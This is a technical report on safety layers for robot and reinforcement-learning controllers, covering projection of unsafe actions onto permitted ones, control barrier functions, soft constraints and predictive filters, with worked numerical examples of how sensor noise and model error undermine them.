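# Safety layers that replace a risky action with the nearest permitted one, and why hand-written constraints fail under noise

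## What a safety layer is and what it has to know

A safety layer is a component between a controller and the machine it drives. It checks each command against a rule about what the machine may do, and replaces any command that breaks the rule with the closest one that satisfies it. All other commands pass through unchanged. Much of the literature calls this component a safety filter.

Take a wheeled robot on its way towards a wall. Its controller asks for a speed of 0.8 metres per second. A distance sensor puts the wall 1.2 metres ahead, and an engineer has set this limit on the speed *v* (in metres per second) at a distance *d* (in metres):

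*v* ≤ 0.5 × (*d* − 0.2)

At 1.2 metres from the wall, the rule permits up to 0.5 metres per second, so the layer lowers the controller's 0.8 to 0.5, the nearest permitted speed, rather than stopping the robot. The limit falls as the robot approaches the wall, so a robot that can change its speed instantly will never get closer than 0.2 metres.

If the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.4 metres, the layer correctly applies the same arithmetic to 1.6 metres and permits 0.7 metres per second. If the error persists, the rule still allows 0.1 metres per second at the moment of contact, and a controller that keeps commanding forward motion will drive the robot into the wall. With an error of 0.1 metres, the robot would have ended up 0.1 metres from the wall instead of 0.2. The 0.2 metres are a margin, extra distance that the engineer added to absorb errors, in this case of up to 0.2 metres.

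The numbers are invented, but *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) used a rule of this form on an industrial robot arm. Once an obstacle came within a set range, the rule capped how fast the gap between arm and obstacle could shrink. The cap was proportional to the distance left before the gap reached a safety threshold.

### States, actions and policies

The state is the set of quantities that describe the system now. For the robot above, it is the distance to the wall, and for an arm it includes the angle and speed of every joint. An action is what the controller sends to the motors at one time step, and a policy is the rule, often a neural network, that proposes an action from the state. A constraint is an inequality that an action must satisfy in a given state to be permitted.

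*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the layer as a function that takes the state and the desired action and returns the actual action. The layer's first aim is to keep the system within its limits, and its second is to stay as close to the desired action as those limits allow. Much of the method's appeal is that this description does not involve the policy's inner workings. Engineers can therefore verify the layer without analysing the network behind it, and they don't have to repeat the work after the network is retrained. The paper adds that a layer raises confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

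Interest in such layers grew with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The program starts out acting more or less at random and discovers that an action is bad by taking it. That is harmless in a video game, but *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) addresses settings where even one bad trial may be unacceptable, such as a data centre whose temperatures and pressures must stay under a ceiling, a robot with limits on its joint angles and torques, or a vehicle that must keep its distance from obstacles.

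### Penalties, masks and backup controllers

The layer uses projection, which means finding the point in a permitted set closest to a given point. Three other safeguards are alternatives to projection, and engineers often combine them.

The simplest method is a penalty, which subtracts from the reward whenever the system does harm. But as Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a learner that loses 100 points for a collision may still collide if it expects to earn more elsewhere. Pham and colleagues showed that the size of the penalty matters a lot. They trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target past an obstacle, with four different penalties for a collision. At 20 points, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle and sometimes hit it while rushing for the target. At 1,000 points, it hit the obstacle less but stayed near its starting pose and ignored the targets.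 Penalties of 100 and 200 points earned similar rewards, with half as many collisions at 200. Someone has to find the right penalty by trial and error, which causes collisions. Dalal and colleagues note that, in general, a program can learn from a penalty only after it has broken the constraint often enough for the penalty to affect its behavior.

A mask acts before the policy chooses, by offering it only the permitted actions. This suits a short list of actions, which software can check one by one. A speed or a steering angle has infinitely many possible values, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) notes that the permitted set often has a complicated shape that is hard to compute explicitly. Projection also needs the constraint, but it only has to find the permitted action nearest to the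 one the policy proposed.

The last alternative is a switch. If the proposed action fails the check, a simpler controller that engineers have already verified takes over, such as one that brakes. Control engineers call this the Simplex architecture. It is easy to understand, but it can be abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car whose only intervention is to brake as hard as it can. Kochdumper and colleagues worry that the substitute action may be so far from the proposed one that the machine never finishes its task.

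Projection changes the action least, but it does not always perform best. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared masking, projection and outright replacement of the action on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a quadrotor. Every method kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Adding a penalty each time the safety check changed an action improved training further. Two small benchmarks do not establish which method is best for cars or robot arms, but they are a reason to consider alternatives to the smallest correction.

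Safety layers also overlap with backup controllers. Dalal and colleagues assume that the learned policy already has a cautious backup, and present their layer partly as a way to make the backup take over less often. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews filters built around the backup itself. For these, the engineer supplies a known manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt, instead of a formula for the safe region, and the filter checks whether the manoeuvre would still work after a proposed action. The review also lists this as a limitation, because the filter doesn't check whether the original policy could have continued safely.

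### What the layer needs, and who supplies it

To calculate the nearest permitted action, the layer needs the constraint, the current state, and a model of what each action does.

A safety layer needs a model to predict what each action will do, because people usually state limits on outcomes (do not touch the wall, keep the room below a certain temperature), while the layer can only choose actions. This is easy to overlook in the robot example because the model is trivial, since moving at half a metre per second for one second brings the wall half a metre closer. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken a rule against hitting the wall, but no action can prevent the crash. A layer for that car needs the stopping distance as well as the position of the wall.

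A person nearly always sets the limit, such as the 0.2 metres or the maximum temperature, but the model can be written by hand or learned from data. Pham and colleagues built theirs from the manufacturer's description of the arm, its equations of motion, and hand-made outlines of its parts for calculating distances. Their constraints are fully hand-written, even though software assembled some of them from the manufacturer's files. Dalal and colleagues kept the hand-set limits but trained a neural network on recorded data to predict how each action changes the quantity under the limit, so their constraint is partly learned. More recent work also learns the boundary of the safe region. Bista describes layers of this sort that check how a policy splits internet traffic between network paths.

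A safety layer gets the state from sensors at every step, often through software that estimates what the sensors cannot measure directly. In their physical trials, Pham and colleagues fixed printed barcodes to the target and the obstacle and tracked them with a camera, so the constraint on the arm was only as good as the camera's estimate of the obstacle's position. They note in their discussion that even a well-defined constraint may take effect at the right moment only if the perception system is accurate.

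Surveys of the field treat these inputs as conditions for any guarantee. *Physical AI* (2026) requires fresh state estimates with justified bounds on their uncertainty, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback when the calculation fails. The calculation can fail because the situation is infeasible, meaning that no available action satisfies all the constraints. Krasowski and colleagues assume in their definitions that the learner can observe the whole state to within a known precision. They also require a model that covers everything safety-relevant the real system might do. Where no such model exists, they say, methods with hard guarantees do not apply. Their check may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. A constraint that rejects many safe actions is called conservative, and it reduces performance.

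### Four sources of trouble

A safety layer can do its calculation perfectly and still let the machine come to harm. The example of the robot and its wall shows each way this can happen.

- Measurement error is the difference between the measured or estimated state and the true one. The sensor reads 1.6 metres when the wall is 1.2 metres away.
- A disturbance is a random or unmodelled push on the system itself. The reading is right, and then someone bumps the robot forward.
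- A wrong model misstates what actions do. The engineer assumed that the robot changes speed at once, but with a full load it takes a second to slow down.
- A constraint may fail to express what people meant by safe. The rule mentions only the wall ahead, and the robot reverses into a person behind it.

Engineers tend to call both disturbances and measurement errors "noise", but they enter the calculation at different points. Kochdumper and colleagues give them separate symbols. In their equations, a disturbance changes how the state moves over time, while a measurement error adds uncertainty to the state from which the prediction starts. If a bump pushes a robot towards a wall, the next reading shows that the robot is closer, and the layer can respond if there is still room. If a sensor always overestimates the distance, the next reading repeats the error, so the layer can't use it to correct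 the mistake.

Disturbance and model error are harder to separate, because a common way to handle an uncertain model is to treat its errors as an additional disturbance of limited size. Krasowski and colleagues write the equations this way. This works as long as the errors stay within the limit. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from it. Bista makes the same point about projection, saying that the corrected action may still be unsafe.

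Better sensors and models can't repair a constraint that leaves out something people cared about. Hobbs and colleagues use an old engineering distinction between verification, which checks whether the system was built right, and validation, which checks whether it was the right system to build. A proof about a safety layer is verification, because it takes the constraint as given. The omission can be deliberate. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers often weaken the goal to "legal" or "passive" safety, under which a collision that another party made inevitable does not count against the machine. That may be the most any vehicle can promise on a public road, but a passenger could reasonably expect "safe" to mean more.

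### Two lines of work

Safety layers come from two lines of work. The older is in control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, and its central tool is the barrier function, a function of the state that is zero or positive inside the region the system must never leave and negative outside it. A control barrier function adds a limit on how fast the system may approach the edge of that region. Krasowski and colleagues, who credit the idea to a 2007 paper by Wieland and Allgöwer, describe a version for learned policies in which the layer finds the nearest permitted action by solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

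The other line of research began in deep reinforcement learning, where OptLayer attached such an optimisation to a neural network in 2017. A year later, Dalal and colleagues replaced the optimisation with a short formula and the hand-written physics with a learned model. Control theorists mostly wanted proofs, while reinforcement learning researchers wanted a policy that could train without accidents and still earn a high reward. The two lines have since largely merged, and Bista teaches the barrier function as one of several ways to correct a learned policy's actions.

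### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof can cover every action a policy might propose, including those nobody thought to test. But it holds only under its assumptions, and it cannot establish that a particular sensor stays within the assumed error limit.

Experiments with accurate sensing show whether the calculation works and how much it reduces performance. Most take place in simulators, where the layer can read the true state directly, so they reveal little about what happens when the layer's estimate of the state is wrong. Experiments that deliberately add sensing error can show how quickly protection weakens as the error grows, but only for the kinds of error added.

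Aircraft and cars provide evidence from real sensors, weather and people, which a simulator cannot. But many of their safety systems switch to a fixed manoeuvre instead of choosing the nearest permitted action. Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter jets from diving into the ground, always rolls an F-16 level and pulls up. Records from these systems are therefore better evidence of how well written limits work outside the laboratory than of the merits of choosing the nearest permitted action.

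## How the nearest permitted action is calculated

If a robot controls only its speed, the nearest permitted action to a command that is too fast is the speed limit. Most machines take several commands at once. A car steers while it brakes, and a drone's controller may set three torques. There are then usually infinitely many ways to bring an unsafe command within its limits, so the safety layer needs a measure of distance and a method for finding the closest permitted action.

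### The projection problem

Most safety layers use ordinary straight-line distance. Write *p* for the proposed action, with components *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Among the actions that satisfy every constraint, the layer looks for the action *a* with the smallest value of

½ × [(*a*₁ − *p*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *p*₂)² + …]

The safety layer replaces the risky action with the permitted action that minimises half the squared distance between the two. The same action also minimises the distance itself, but the squared form is easier to differentiate.

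The calculation is simplest when the constraints are linear, meaning that each one sets an upper limit on a weighted sum of the action's components. With two components, a linear constraint permits every action on one side of a straight line in the plane of possible actions. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, a standard problem that existing software solves quickly.

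The program has exactly one solution as long as at least one action is permitted. If two different permitted actions were equally close to the proposal, the point halfway between them would be closer than either. That point would also be permitted, because its weighted sums are the averages of the two actions' sums, so neither action would be the nearest.

Two permitted actions can be equally near the risky one when the permitted region has a hole or a dent. A car heading straight for a post could swerve equally far to the left or to the right, and a tiny change in the post's measured position would change which direction the layer chooses. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) rule out such ties in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* by assuming that the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted actions stays inside it. They call the assumption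 mild, since engineers usually replace a complicated safe region with a simpler convex one that fits inside it. The layer then forbids some safe actions, such as every swerve to the left.

### Predicting the safety signal

To turn a limit on an outcome into a limit on the action, Dalal and colleagues use a deliberately simple model. They call the quantity under the limit a safety signal, and approximate its value one step ahead as

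next signal ≈ *c* + *g*(*s*)·*a*

Here *c* is the current signal and *s* is the state. The list *g*(*s*) contains one sensitivity per component of the action, and the dot means multiplying the two lists component by component and adding the results. If *g* is (3, 4), raising the first component of the action by 0.1 raises the next signal by 0.3.

A small neural network calculates *g* from the state. The network can represent complicated behavior, such as a heater that has more effect in a cold room, but once the state is fixed, *g* is a few numbers and the constraint is linear in the action. Dalal and colleagues first tried a network that took both the state and the action as inputs. It corrected actions to safe ones, but it required a numerical search at every step, which was slow and could settle on an action that was only locally the best. A later method, the Unrolling Safety Layer, also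 searches at every step. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes it as repeatedly adjusting the action in the direction that lowers a learned estimate of future harm.

To train the network for *g*, Dalal and colleagues let the simulated machine take random actions for 1,000 episodes per task and recorded the signal before and after each action. They then chose the network's weights to minimise the squared error of the predicted next signal. Ten hidden neurons were enough. When they held one random action fixed through each episode, the network predicted its data more accurately, but the safety layer protected less well than one trained on more varied data, in which the action changed at every step.

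Random actions may also lead to different states from those a trained policy visits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore keep training *g* alongside the policy in *SafeRL-Kit*, a set of driving benchmarks. They also leave the layer off during a warm-up period so that it doesn't make meaningless corrections. Dalal and colleagues had found no benefit from continued training, though their tasks were simpler.

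The model always predicts that an action of zero will leave the signal unchanged. That is right for a ball whose velocity is the action, but wrong for a spaceship that coasts with its engines off. Dalal and colleagues compensate by setting the limit a little short of the wall, but the constraint still does not account for momentum.

### The correction in one formula

With a single constraint, *c* + *g*·*a* ≤ *L*, where *L* is the limit, basic geometry is enough to find the nearest permitted action. If the proposed action satisfies the constraint, the layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the nearest permitted action lies on the boundary, where *c* + *g*·*a* = *L*, because the layer could move any point inside the boundary closer to the proposal without violating the constraint.

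The shortest route from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle. The direction of *g* is at a right angle to the boundary, since moving along the boundary leaves *g*·*a* unchanged. The correction is therefore some multiple λ of *g*:

*a* = *p* − λ*g*

Putting this into the boundary equation gives *c* + *g*·*p* − λ(*g*·*g*) = *L*, and so

λ = (*c* + *g*·*p* − *L*) / (*g*·*g*)

The top of the fraction is the predicted excess, the amount by which the proposal would overshoot the limit. The bottom is the squared length of *g*. If the result is negative, the proposal was safe, and the layer sets λ to zero. λ is called a Lagrange multiplier.

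Suppose the proposed action is (1, 1), *g* = (3, 4), the current signal is 0 and the limit is 2. The predicted signal is 3 + 4 = 7, which exceeds the limit by 5. The squared length of *g* is 9 + 16 = 25, so λ is 5/25 = 0.2. The layer subtracts 0.2 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8) from the proposed action and sends (0.4, 0.2) to the motors. The predicted signal is then 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2, exactly the limit.

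The distance moved is the excess divided by the length of *g*, here 5/5 = 1. If the network outputs sensitivities ten times smaller for the same excess, the layer moves the action ten times as far. A small error in *g* can make the correction badly wrong when *g* is close to zero. If *g* is exactly zero, the formula fails because no action affects the signal.

Every corrected action lies on the boundary, which leaves no margin for error. If the true signal in the example was 0.1 rather than 0, the next one will be 2.1, which is over the limit. Changing the action after the correction can have the same effect, and training software often adds random noise to actions so that the policy tries new ones. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) adds this noise after the projection, so it can push a corrected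 action back over the limit.

Projection also creates a problem for learning. The proposals (1, 1), (1.6, 1.8) and (3.4, 4.2) lie on one line perpendicular to the boundary, so the layer turns each of them into (0.4, 0.2). They all earn the same reward, even though (1, 1) was much closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. It affects training even if engineers build the projection into the policy network and calculate gradients through it, because the gradient vanishes in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the squared size of the correction, which encourages the learner to propose actions nearer the permitted region.

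### What counts as near

Straight-line distance treats a change of 0.1 in one component as equal to a change of 0.1 in any other. Suppose that changes to the first component cost four times as much. The layer now minimises

½ × [4(*a*₁ − 1)² + (*a*₂ − 1)²]

The derivation is the same except that the correction divides each component of *g* by its weight. The multiplier becomes 5 / (9/4 + 16), or about 0.274, and the corrected action is about (0.79, −0.10). Like (0.4, 0.2), this action meets the limit exactly, but its second component has changed sign. If that component is a wheel's speed, the wheel turns slowly backwards instead of slowly forwards.

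An engineer can weight one component of an action more heavily than another without noticing. If the engineer expresses the first component in units half as large, the numerical value of every change to it doubles and the square of that value quadruples, which has the same effect as giving the component a weight of four. When an action combines torques with angles, or steering with braking, the units determine what "nearest" means unless someone sets the weights deliberately.

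The nearest permitted action is not always the least disruptive one. A small change in steering on a motorway can disrupt a journey more than a large change in throttle. Lin and Xu (2026) argue in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* that straight-line projection ignores long-term performance. They instead weight the distance using the curvature of the action-value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward after each action. The curvature indicates how sensitive that reward is to changes in each direction. Searching directly for the permitted action with the highest estimated value can be slow and can have several local solutions, whereas weighted projection has a single solution, as straight-line projection does. They prove a limit on how much value the weighted correction loses compared with the best safe action, and in simulations of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) it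 lost less than straight-line projection. However, the weights depend on the quality of the learned estimate and reflect only the value of the task, so a designer who wants the least harmful correction has to include harm in the distance or the constraints.

### Several limits at once

The formula for λ deals with one constraint. When there are several, Dalal and colleagues calculate a multiplier for each and apply only the correction with the largest multiplier. They assume that at most one constraint is active, meaning that the chosen action meets it exactly. They argue that a vehicle avoiding obstacles usually has one obstacle closest to it, and they report that corners caused no problems in their simulations.

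Suppose the worked example has a second limit, that the first component must be at least 0.5, perhaps because an aircraft would stall below that speed. The proposal (1, 1) satisfies the second limit, so that limit's multiplier is zero and the layer again returns (0.4, 0.2), which breaks the second limit. The correct answer is (0.5, 0.125), where both constraints are active. Raising the first component to 0.5 in a separate step afterwards gives (0.5, 0.2), whose predicted signal of 2.3 breaks the original limit.

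The rule of picking the largest multiplier can fail even when only one constraint is active, because the multiplier depends on how each constraint is scaled. For example, if an action has a single component and the proposal is 1, the constraints *a* ≤ 0 and 0.1*a* ≤ 0.05 have multipliers of 1 and 5. The rule picks the second constraint and returns 0.5, although the right answer is 0. Dalal and colleagues overlook this case in their proof. Comparing how far each constraint requires the action to move, instead of comparing multipliers, fixes the rule. The flaw makes no difference if all the sensitivities have similar lengths, as one would expect for distances to identical walls.

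A numerical solver avoids both problems by handling all the constraints together. Pham and colleagues used one on an industrial arm with 36 joint constraints and 20 collision constraints. The action was the change in each joint's angle over the next step, which made most limits easy to write in linear form. A joint limited to one radian per second can turn at most 0.1 radians in a tenth of a second, and a joint 0.05 radians from its stop can move at most 0.05 radians towards it. Torque limits were harder to write this way, so they estimated acceleration from the difference between successive velocities, which makes the predicted torque linear in the action too. The solver typically took about five iterations, and the layer added about 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond step.

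For a small problem, software can try every combination of active constraints. *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) corrects the three torques of a simulated quadrotor under five constraints. Four limit its tilt, and the fifth requires an energy-like quantity, calculated from its tilt error and rotation, to keep decreasing. Because the action has three components, at most three independent constraints can be active at once, which leaves 26 combinations, including the one with no active constraint. The software solves a small set of equations for each combination, discards every result that breaks a constraint or has a negative multiplier, and keeps the remaining result closest to the original action.

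Cesareo and colleagues also tested a layer that applied the corrections one after another. To satisfy the energy condition, it scaled down all three torques together, which nearly switched them off when the drone was far off course and needed them most. When the drone started well away from a circular path that was not part of training, the sequential version was off by 0.35 metres on average and the joint calculation by 0.04 metres.

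Another option is to merge the constraints into one, so that the short formula works again. Dalal and colleagues suggest limiting the smallest of several distances, but they tried this only briefly, with two constraints on their easiest task. Using the smallest distance also makes the direction of *g* flip abruptly from one obstacle to another as a machine passes the midpoint between them. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation and keeps a closed formula.

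### Curved limits and lists of actions

When the list of actions is short, none of this is necessary, because software can mask out the forbidden actions and pick the nearest one left. The distance between "brake" and "turn left" is hard to define, so it is often more sensible to choose the permitted action that the policy rates highest.

Curved constraints are harder, and the usual approach is to linearise them, which means replacing the curve with a straight line that approximates it near the current action. Suppose a drone's total sideways thrust must satisfy *a*₁² + *a*₂² ≤ 1, which limits it to a circle of radius 1, and the policy proposes (2, 0). The nearest permitted action is (1, 0). Linearising at the proposal gives the rule *a*₁ ≤ 1.25, so the corrected action is still outside the circle. Repeating the procedure from there gives 1.025 and then 1.0003. Each round gets closer, but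 a layer that stops after one round returns an action that satisfies the approximation and still breaks the true limit.

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", removes the need to correct actions afterwards by changing what the policy's outputs mean. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, extend the method to wheeled robots and to robots that work beside people. It starts by turning each inequality into an equation. If *q* is the robot's position and the constraint is *c*(*q*) ≤ 0, the original version adds a slack variable μ, an extra number that records the remaining room:

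*c*(*q*) + ½μ² = 0

The combinations of *q* and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. At each point, the software calculates the directions that run along the surface, and the policy's output selects a movement only in those directions. Because the machine moves in small finite steps, it drifts slightly off the surface, and an additional term in the calculation steers it back.

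For a single position *q* that must not exceed 1, this slack variable and the projection formula in Liu and colleagues' paper multiply the commanded velocity by 2(1 − *q*) / (1 + 2(1 − *q*)). The robot moves at two thirds of the commanded speed at position 0, half at 0.5, one sixth at 0.9, and not at all at 1. Unlike a projection, this scaling slows commands that are already permitted, even far from the limit. Liu and colleagues therefore designed a different slack variable that leaves actions nearly unchanged until the robot is close to the limit.

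ATACOM still depends on the constraint. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), which attaches it to large general-purpose robot policies, assumes access to the robot's model, its state and an explicit formula for the constraint function. The paper calls this last requirement strong but realistic in most practical cases, especially where safety is critical. Liu and colleagues partly relax it by training a network to estimate the distance to a person's body, whose shape is too complicated to represent with a few spheres. A theoretical follow-up, *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), shows that a system starting close enough to the surface converges to it.

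### When no action is permitted

Motors have their own limits, which can conflict with the safety limit. In the earlier example, with *g* = (3, 4) and a limit of 2, if each component of the action must lie between −1 and 1, an action can lower the signal by at most 7. If the signal is already at 10, the lowest achievable value is 3, which is above the limit, so the situation is infeasible.

The short formula does not account for this, because it contains no bounds on the action. With a signal of 10 it returns (−0.8, −1.4), which the motors cannot carry out. Even when a permitted action exists, cutting the second component back to −1 can miss it. With a signal of 8, the formula gives (−0.56, −1.08), and cutting that back to (−0.56, −1) leaves a predicted signal of 2.32, which is over the limit. The action (−0.67, −1) would have met the limit. The layer therefore has to include the motor limits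 among its constraints when it solves the problem.

Cesareo and colleagues report that their solver always found a solution, but none of their five constraints limits the torque itself. This makes a solution easier to find but possibly harder to carry out. In a test that started far from the intended path, the simulated drone rolled to 99.9 degrees despite a limit of 60. If the solver had failed, their safety layer would have applied the policy's uncorrected action, limited only to what the motors can deliver.

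Sheebaelhamd and colleagues let the constraints give way instead. They add a slack variable ε to each limit, which here measures how far the layer may exceed it, and charge a price ρ for using it. Apart from a constant factor, the layer minimises

½ × (squared distance to *p*) + ρ × (sum of all ε), subject to *c* + *g*·*a* ≤ *L* + ε and ε ≥ 0 for each constraint

When a permitted action exists, any ρ larger than every multiplier in the original problem gives the same answer as before. In the worked example the multiplier was 0.2. With ρ at 0.1, the layer would stop at (0.7, 0.6) and leave the signal at 4.5, even though it could have met the limit of 2. Any ρ above 0.2 gives (0.4, 0.2). The right multiplier changes from state to state and is slow to calculate, so Sheebaelhamd and colleagues used a large value, 1,000. In the infeasible case with a signal of 10, a large ρ produces (−1, −1) and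 a signal of 3, which exceeds the limit by as little as possible.

The experiments used three simulated agents moving towards targets in a plane. Avoiding a collision constrains both agents involved, so several constraints are often active at once. Under normal conditions, strict and soft constraints both prevented every collision. When the experimenters disturbed the agents after each step, 56.7 per cent of episodes included situations where no action satisfied every constraint. Training over 8,000 episodes then produced about 195,000 collisions without a layer, 112,000 with strict constraints and 3,900 with soft ones. When agents started in unsafe positions, the counts were about 174,000, 27,000 and 4,000, in the same order, though the soft version earned less reward than the strict one.

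Much of that gap arose because the strict version left the action uncorrected when it found no solution. A strict layer that switched to a tested braking manoeuvre might have done much better, but the experiment did not include one.

A soft constraint removes the safety guarantee, because the layer may now return an action that breaks a limit. Searching directly for the least-violating action also removes it. With both methods, engineers must decide which limits matter more, because a sum of slack variables may add degrees of tilt to metres of clearance. They also have to monitor the slack to find out when the machine has left the region where the proof applies, since the solver now always returns an answer instead of reporting a failure.

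## Constraints that look beyond the next step

Many simple constraints check only the next time step. This is not far enough ahead for a heavy or fast machine, even with exact sensor readings.

Suppose a vehicle is 10 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 8 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most 2 metres per second each second. A vehicle with speed *v* and braking limit *b* needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop, which is 64/4 = 16 metres here. A rule that checks only the next 0.1 seconds predicts that the vehicle will move 0.8 metres and still be 9.2 metres from the wall, so it permits the vehicle to maintain its speed. It does the same for the next eleven steps. With 0.4 metres left, the rule rejects the command to maintain speed, but even full braking would carry the vehicle 0.79 metres in the next step. No permitted action exists, and the vehicle hits the wall at almost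 8 metres per second.

Braking at 10 metres would have reduced the impact speed to about 4.9 metres per second but would not have prevented the crash. Roboticists call the vehicle's state at that point an inevitable collision state. A fixed margin of 16 metres would prevent the crash at this speed, but it would also stop a vehicle travelling at 1 metre per second from coming within 16 metres of the wall, although that vehicle needs only 0.25 metres to stop. The constraint therefore has to depend on speed as well as distance.

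### Control barrier functions

A natural measure of safety for this vehicle is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/4

Here *d* is the distance to the wall and *v* is the speed towards it. At 10 metres and 8 metres per second, *h* is −6. *h* is a barrier function because it is zero or positive whenever the vehicle can still stop in time and negative otherwise. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) derives the same formula and shows that it describes the largest possible safe set for a vehicle of this kind.

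A control barrier function comes with a limit on how fast *h* may fall:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h*

The engineer chooses the positive constant γ. The value of *h* is allowed to fall quickly when it is large, but not at all when it is zero. A more general version replaces γ*h* with any continuous, strictly increasing function of *h* that equals zero when *h* is zero. The function *h* qualifies as a control barrier function only if, at every state in the safe set, at least one available action satisfies the limit.

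The robot in this report's first example followed such a rule. With *h* = *d* − 0.2 and γ = 0.5, the limit becomes *v* ≤ 0.5 × (*d* − 0.2). This limit was enough because the robot could change its speed instantly.

The central theorem, as stated in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), is that if *h* is a control barrier function, a system that starts in the safe set stays there under any controller that satisfies the limit throughout the set and whose actions don't jump when the state changes slightly. The reason is easiest to see for the version with γ*h*, where *h* can fall by at most γ times its current value per second. After *t* seconds, *h* is therefore at least *h*(0) × e^(−γ*t*), where *h*(0) is its starting value, and this bound shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

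The limit on how fast *h* may fall makes the layer intervene before *h* reaches zero. In principle, the layer could wait until *h* is zero and only then forbid any further fall, but Derajić points out that this would let the system approach the edge of the safe set at full speed.

### The quadratic program and the braking vehicle

The layer still has to turn the limit on *h* into a limit on the action. For many machines, the rate of change of *h* in a given state *s* is *f*(*s*) + *g*(*s*)·*a*. The first term is the rate with an action of zero, and *g*(*s*) is again a list of sensitivities. The layer then solves the previous section's quadratic program for the proposed action *p*, with the limit on *h* as its constraint. It minimises

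½ × (squared distance between *a* and *p*), subject to *f*(*s*) + *g*(*s*)·*a* ≥ −γ*h*(*s*)

Because there is only one linear constraint, the short projection formula is enough.

For the vehicle, the action is its acceleration. The vehicle approaches the wall at speed *v*, so *f* is −*v*. Accelerating also lengthens the stopping distance, so *g* is −*v*/2. The constraint becomes

*a* ≤ −2 + 2γ*h*/*v*

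With γ = 0.5 and a speed of 8 metres per second, the vehicle may accelerate at up to 1 m/s² when it is 40 metres from the wall. At 32 metres it may keep its speed, at 20 metres it must brake at 1.5 m/s², and at 16 metres it must brake at the full 2 m/s². At 10 metres the formula requires 2.75 m/s², which is more than the brakes can provide. Full braking satisfies the constraint as long as *h* is zero or positive, so *h* is valid. With γ = 2, the vehicle could keep its speed until it was 20 metres away, but it would have to brake more abruptly.

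If an engineer chose *h* = *d*, the constraint would give the layer nothing to correct, because the distance changes at a rate of −*v*, which does not contain the acceleration. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard remedy that chains several limits together. For the vehicle, one limit would keep the speed below γ₁*d*, and a second would restrict how fast the speed may approach that limit.

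This construction ignores the strength of the brakes. If both rates are 1, a vehicle 8 metres from the wall may travel at 8 metres per second, but the second limit requires it to brake at 8 m/s², four times the brakes' maximum. Lowering γ₁ to 0.25 fixes this for a vehicle whose top speed is 8 metres per second, but the vehicle then needs 32 metres of room at that speed, although 16 would be enough.

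### The discrete-time form

Software chooses actions at intervals, so engineers often write the limit for one step at a time:

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × *h*(now)

Now γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the largest share of *h* that the system may lose in one step. If *h* is 4 and γ is 0.05, the next value must be at least 3.8. After *k* steps, *h* is at least (1 − γ)^*k* times its starting value.

This check covers only one step, like the rule that let the vehicle crash. It works because *h* already contains the stopping distance.

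Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, describe γ as a single parameter that adjusts how the layer behaves. When γ is 1, the layer only requires the next *h* to be zero or positive, so it tends to intervene late and abruptly. When γ is near 0, the layer barely lets *h* fall, which produces smooth but conservative movement. They suggest small values for machines with slow actuators or noisy measurements. This form of the constraint, which a drone experiment with degraded sensing uses later in this report, can be harder to solve than the continuous version because *h* at the next state is often not linear in the action.

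### Backup trajectories

A predictive safety filter accepts an action only if it can find a safe way to continue afterwards, so it does not need a formula for *h*. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposed a filter that searches at every step for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the policy's proposal. The sequence must respect all limits and end in a terminal safe set, a region where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the vehicle, ending at a standstill in front of the wall is enough. The filter carries out only the first action and then plans again.

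If the vehicle is 20 metres from the wall and the policy proposes holding 8 metres per second for another 0.1 seconds, the filter allows it, because the remaining 19.2 metres are enough to stop. At 16.5 metres, holding that speed would leave 15.7 metres, which is too short. The filter therefore applies the gentlest braking that still leaves room to stop, about 0.74 m/s².

If the search fails, the filter follows the rest of the last valid plan and then hands over to the known controller. With an exact model, that plan still works because the system has moved as predicted.

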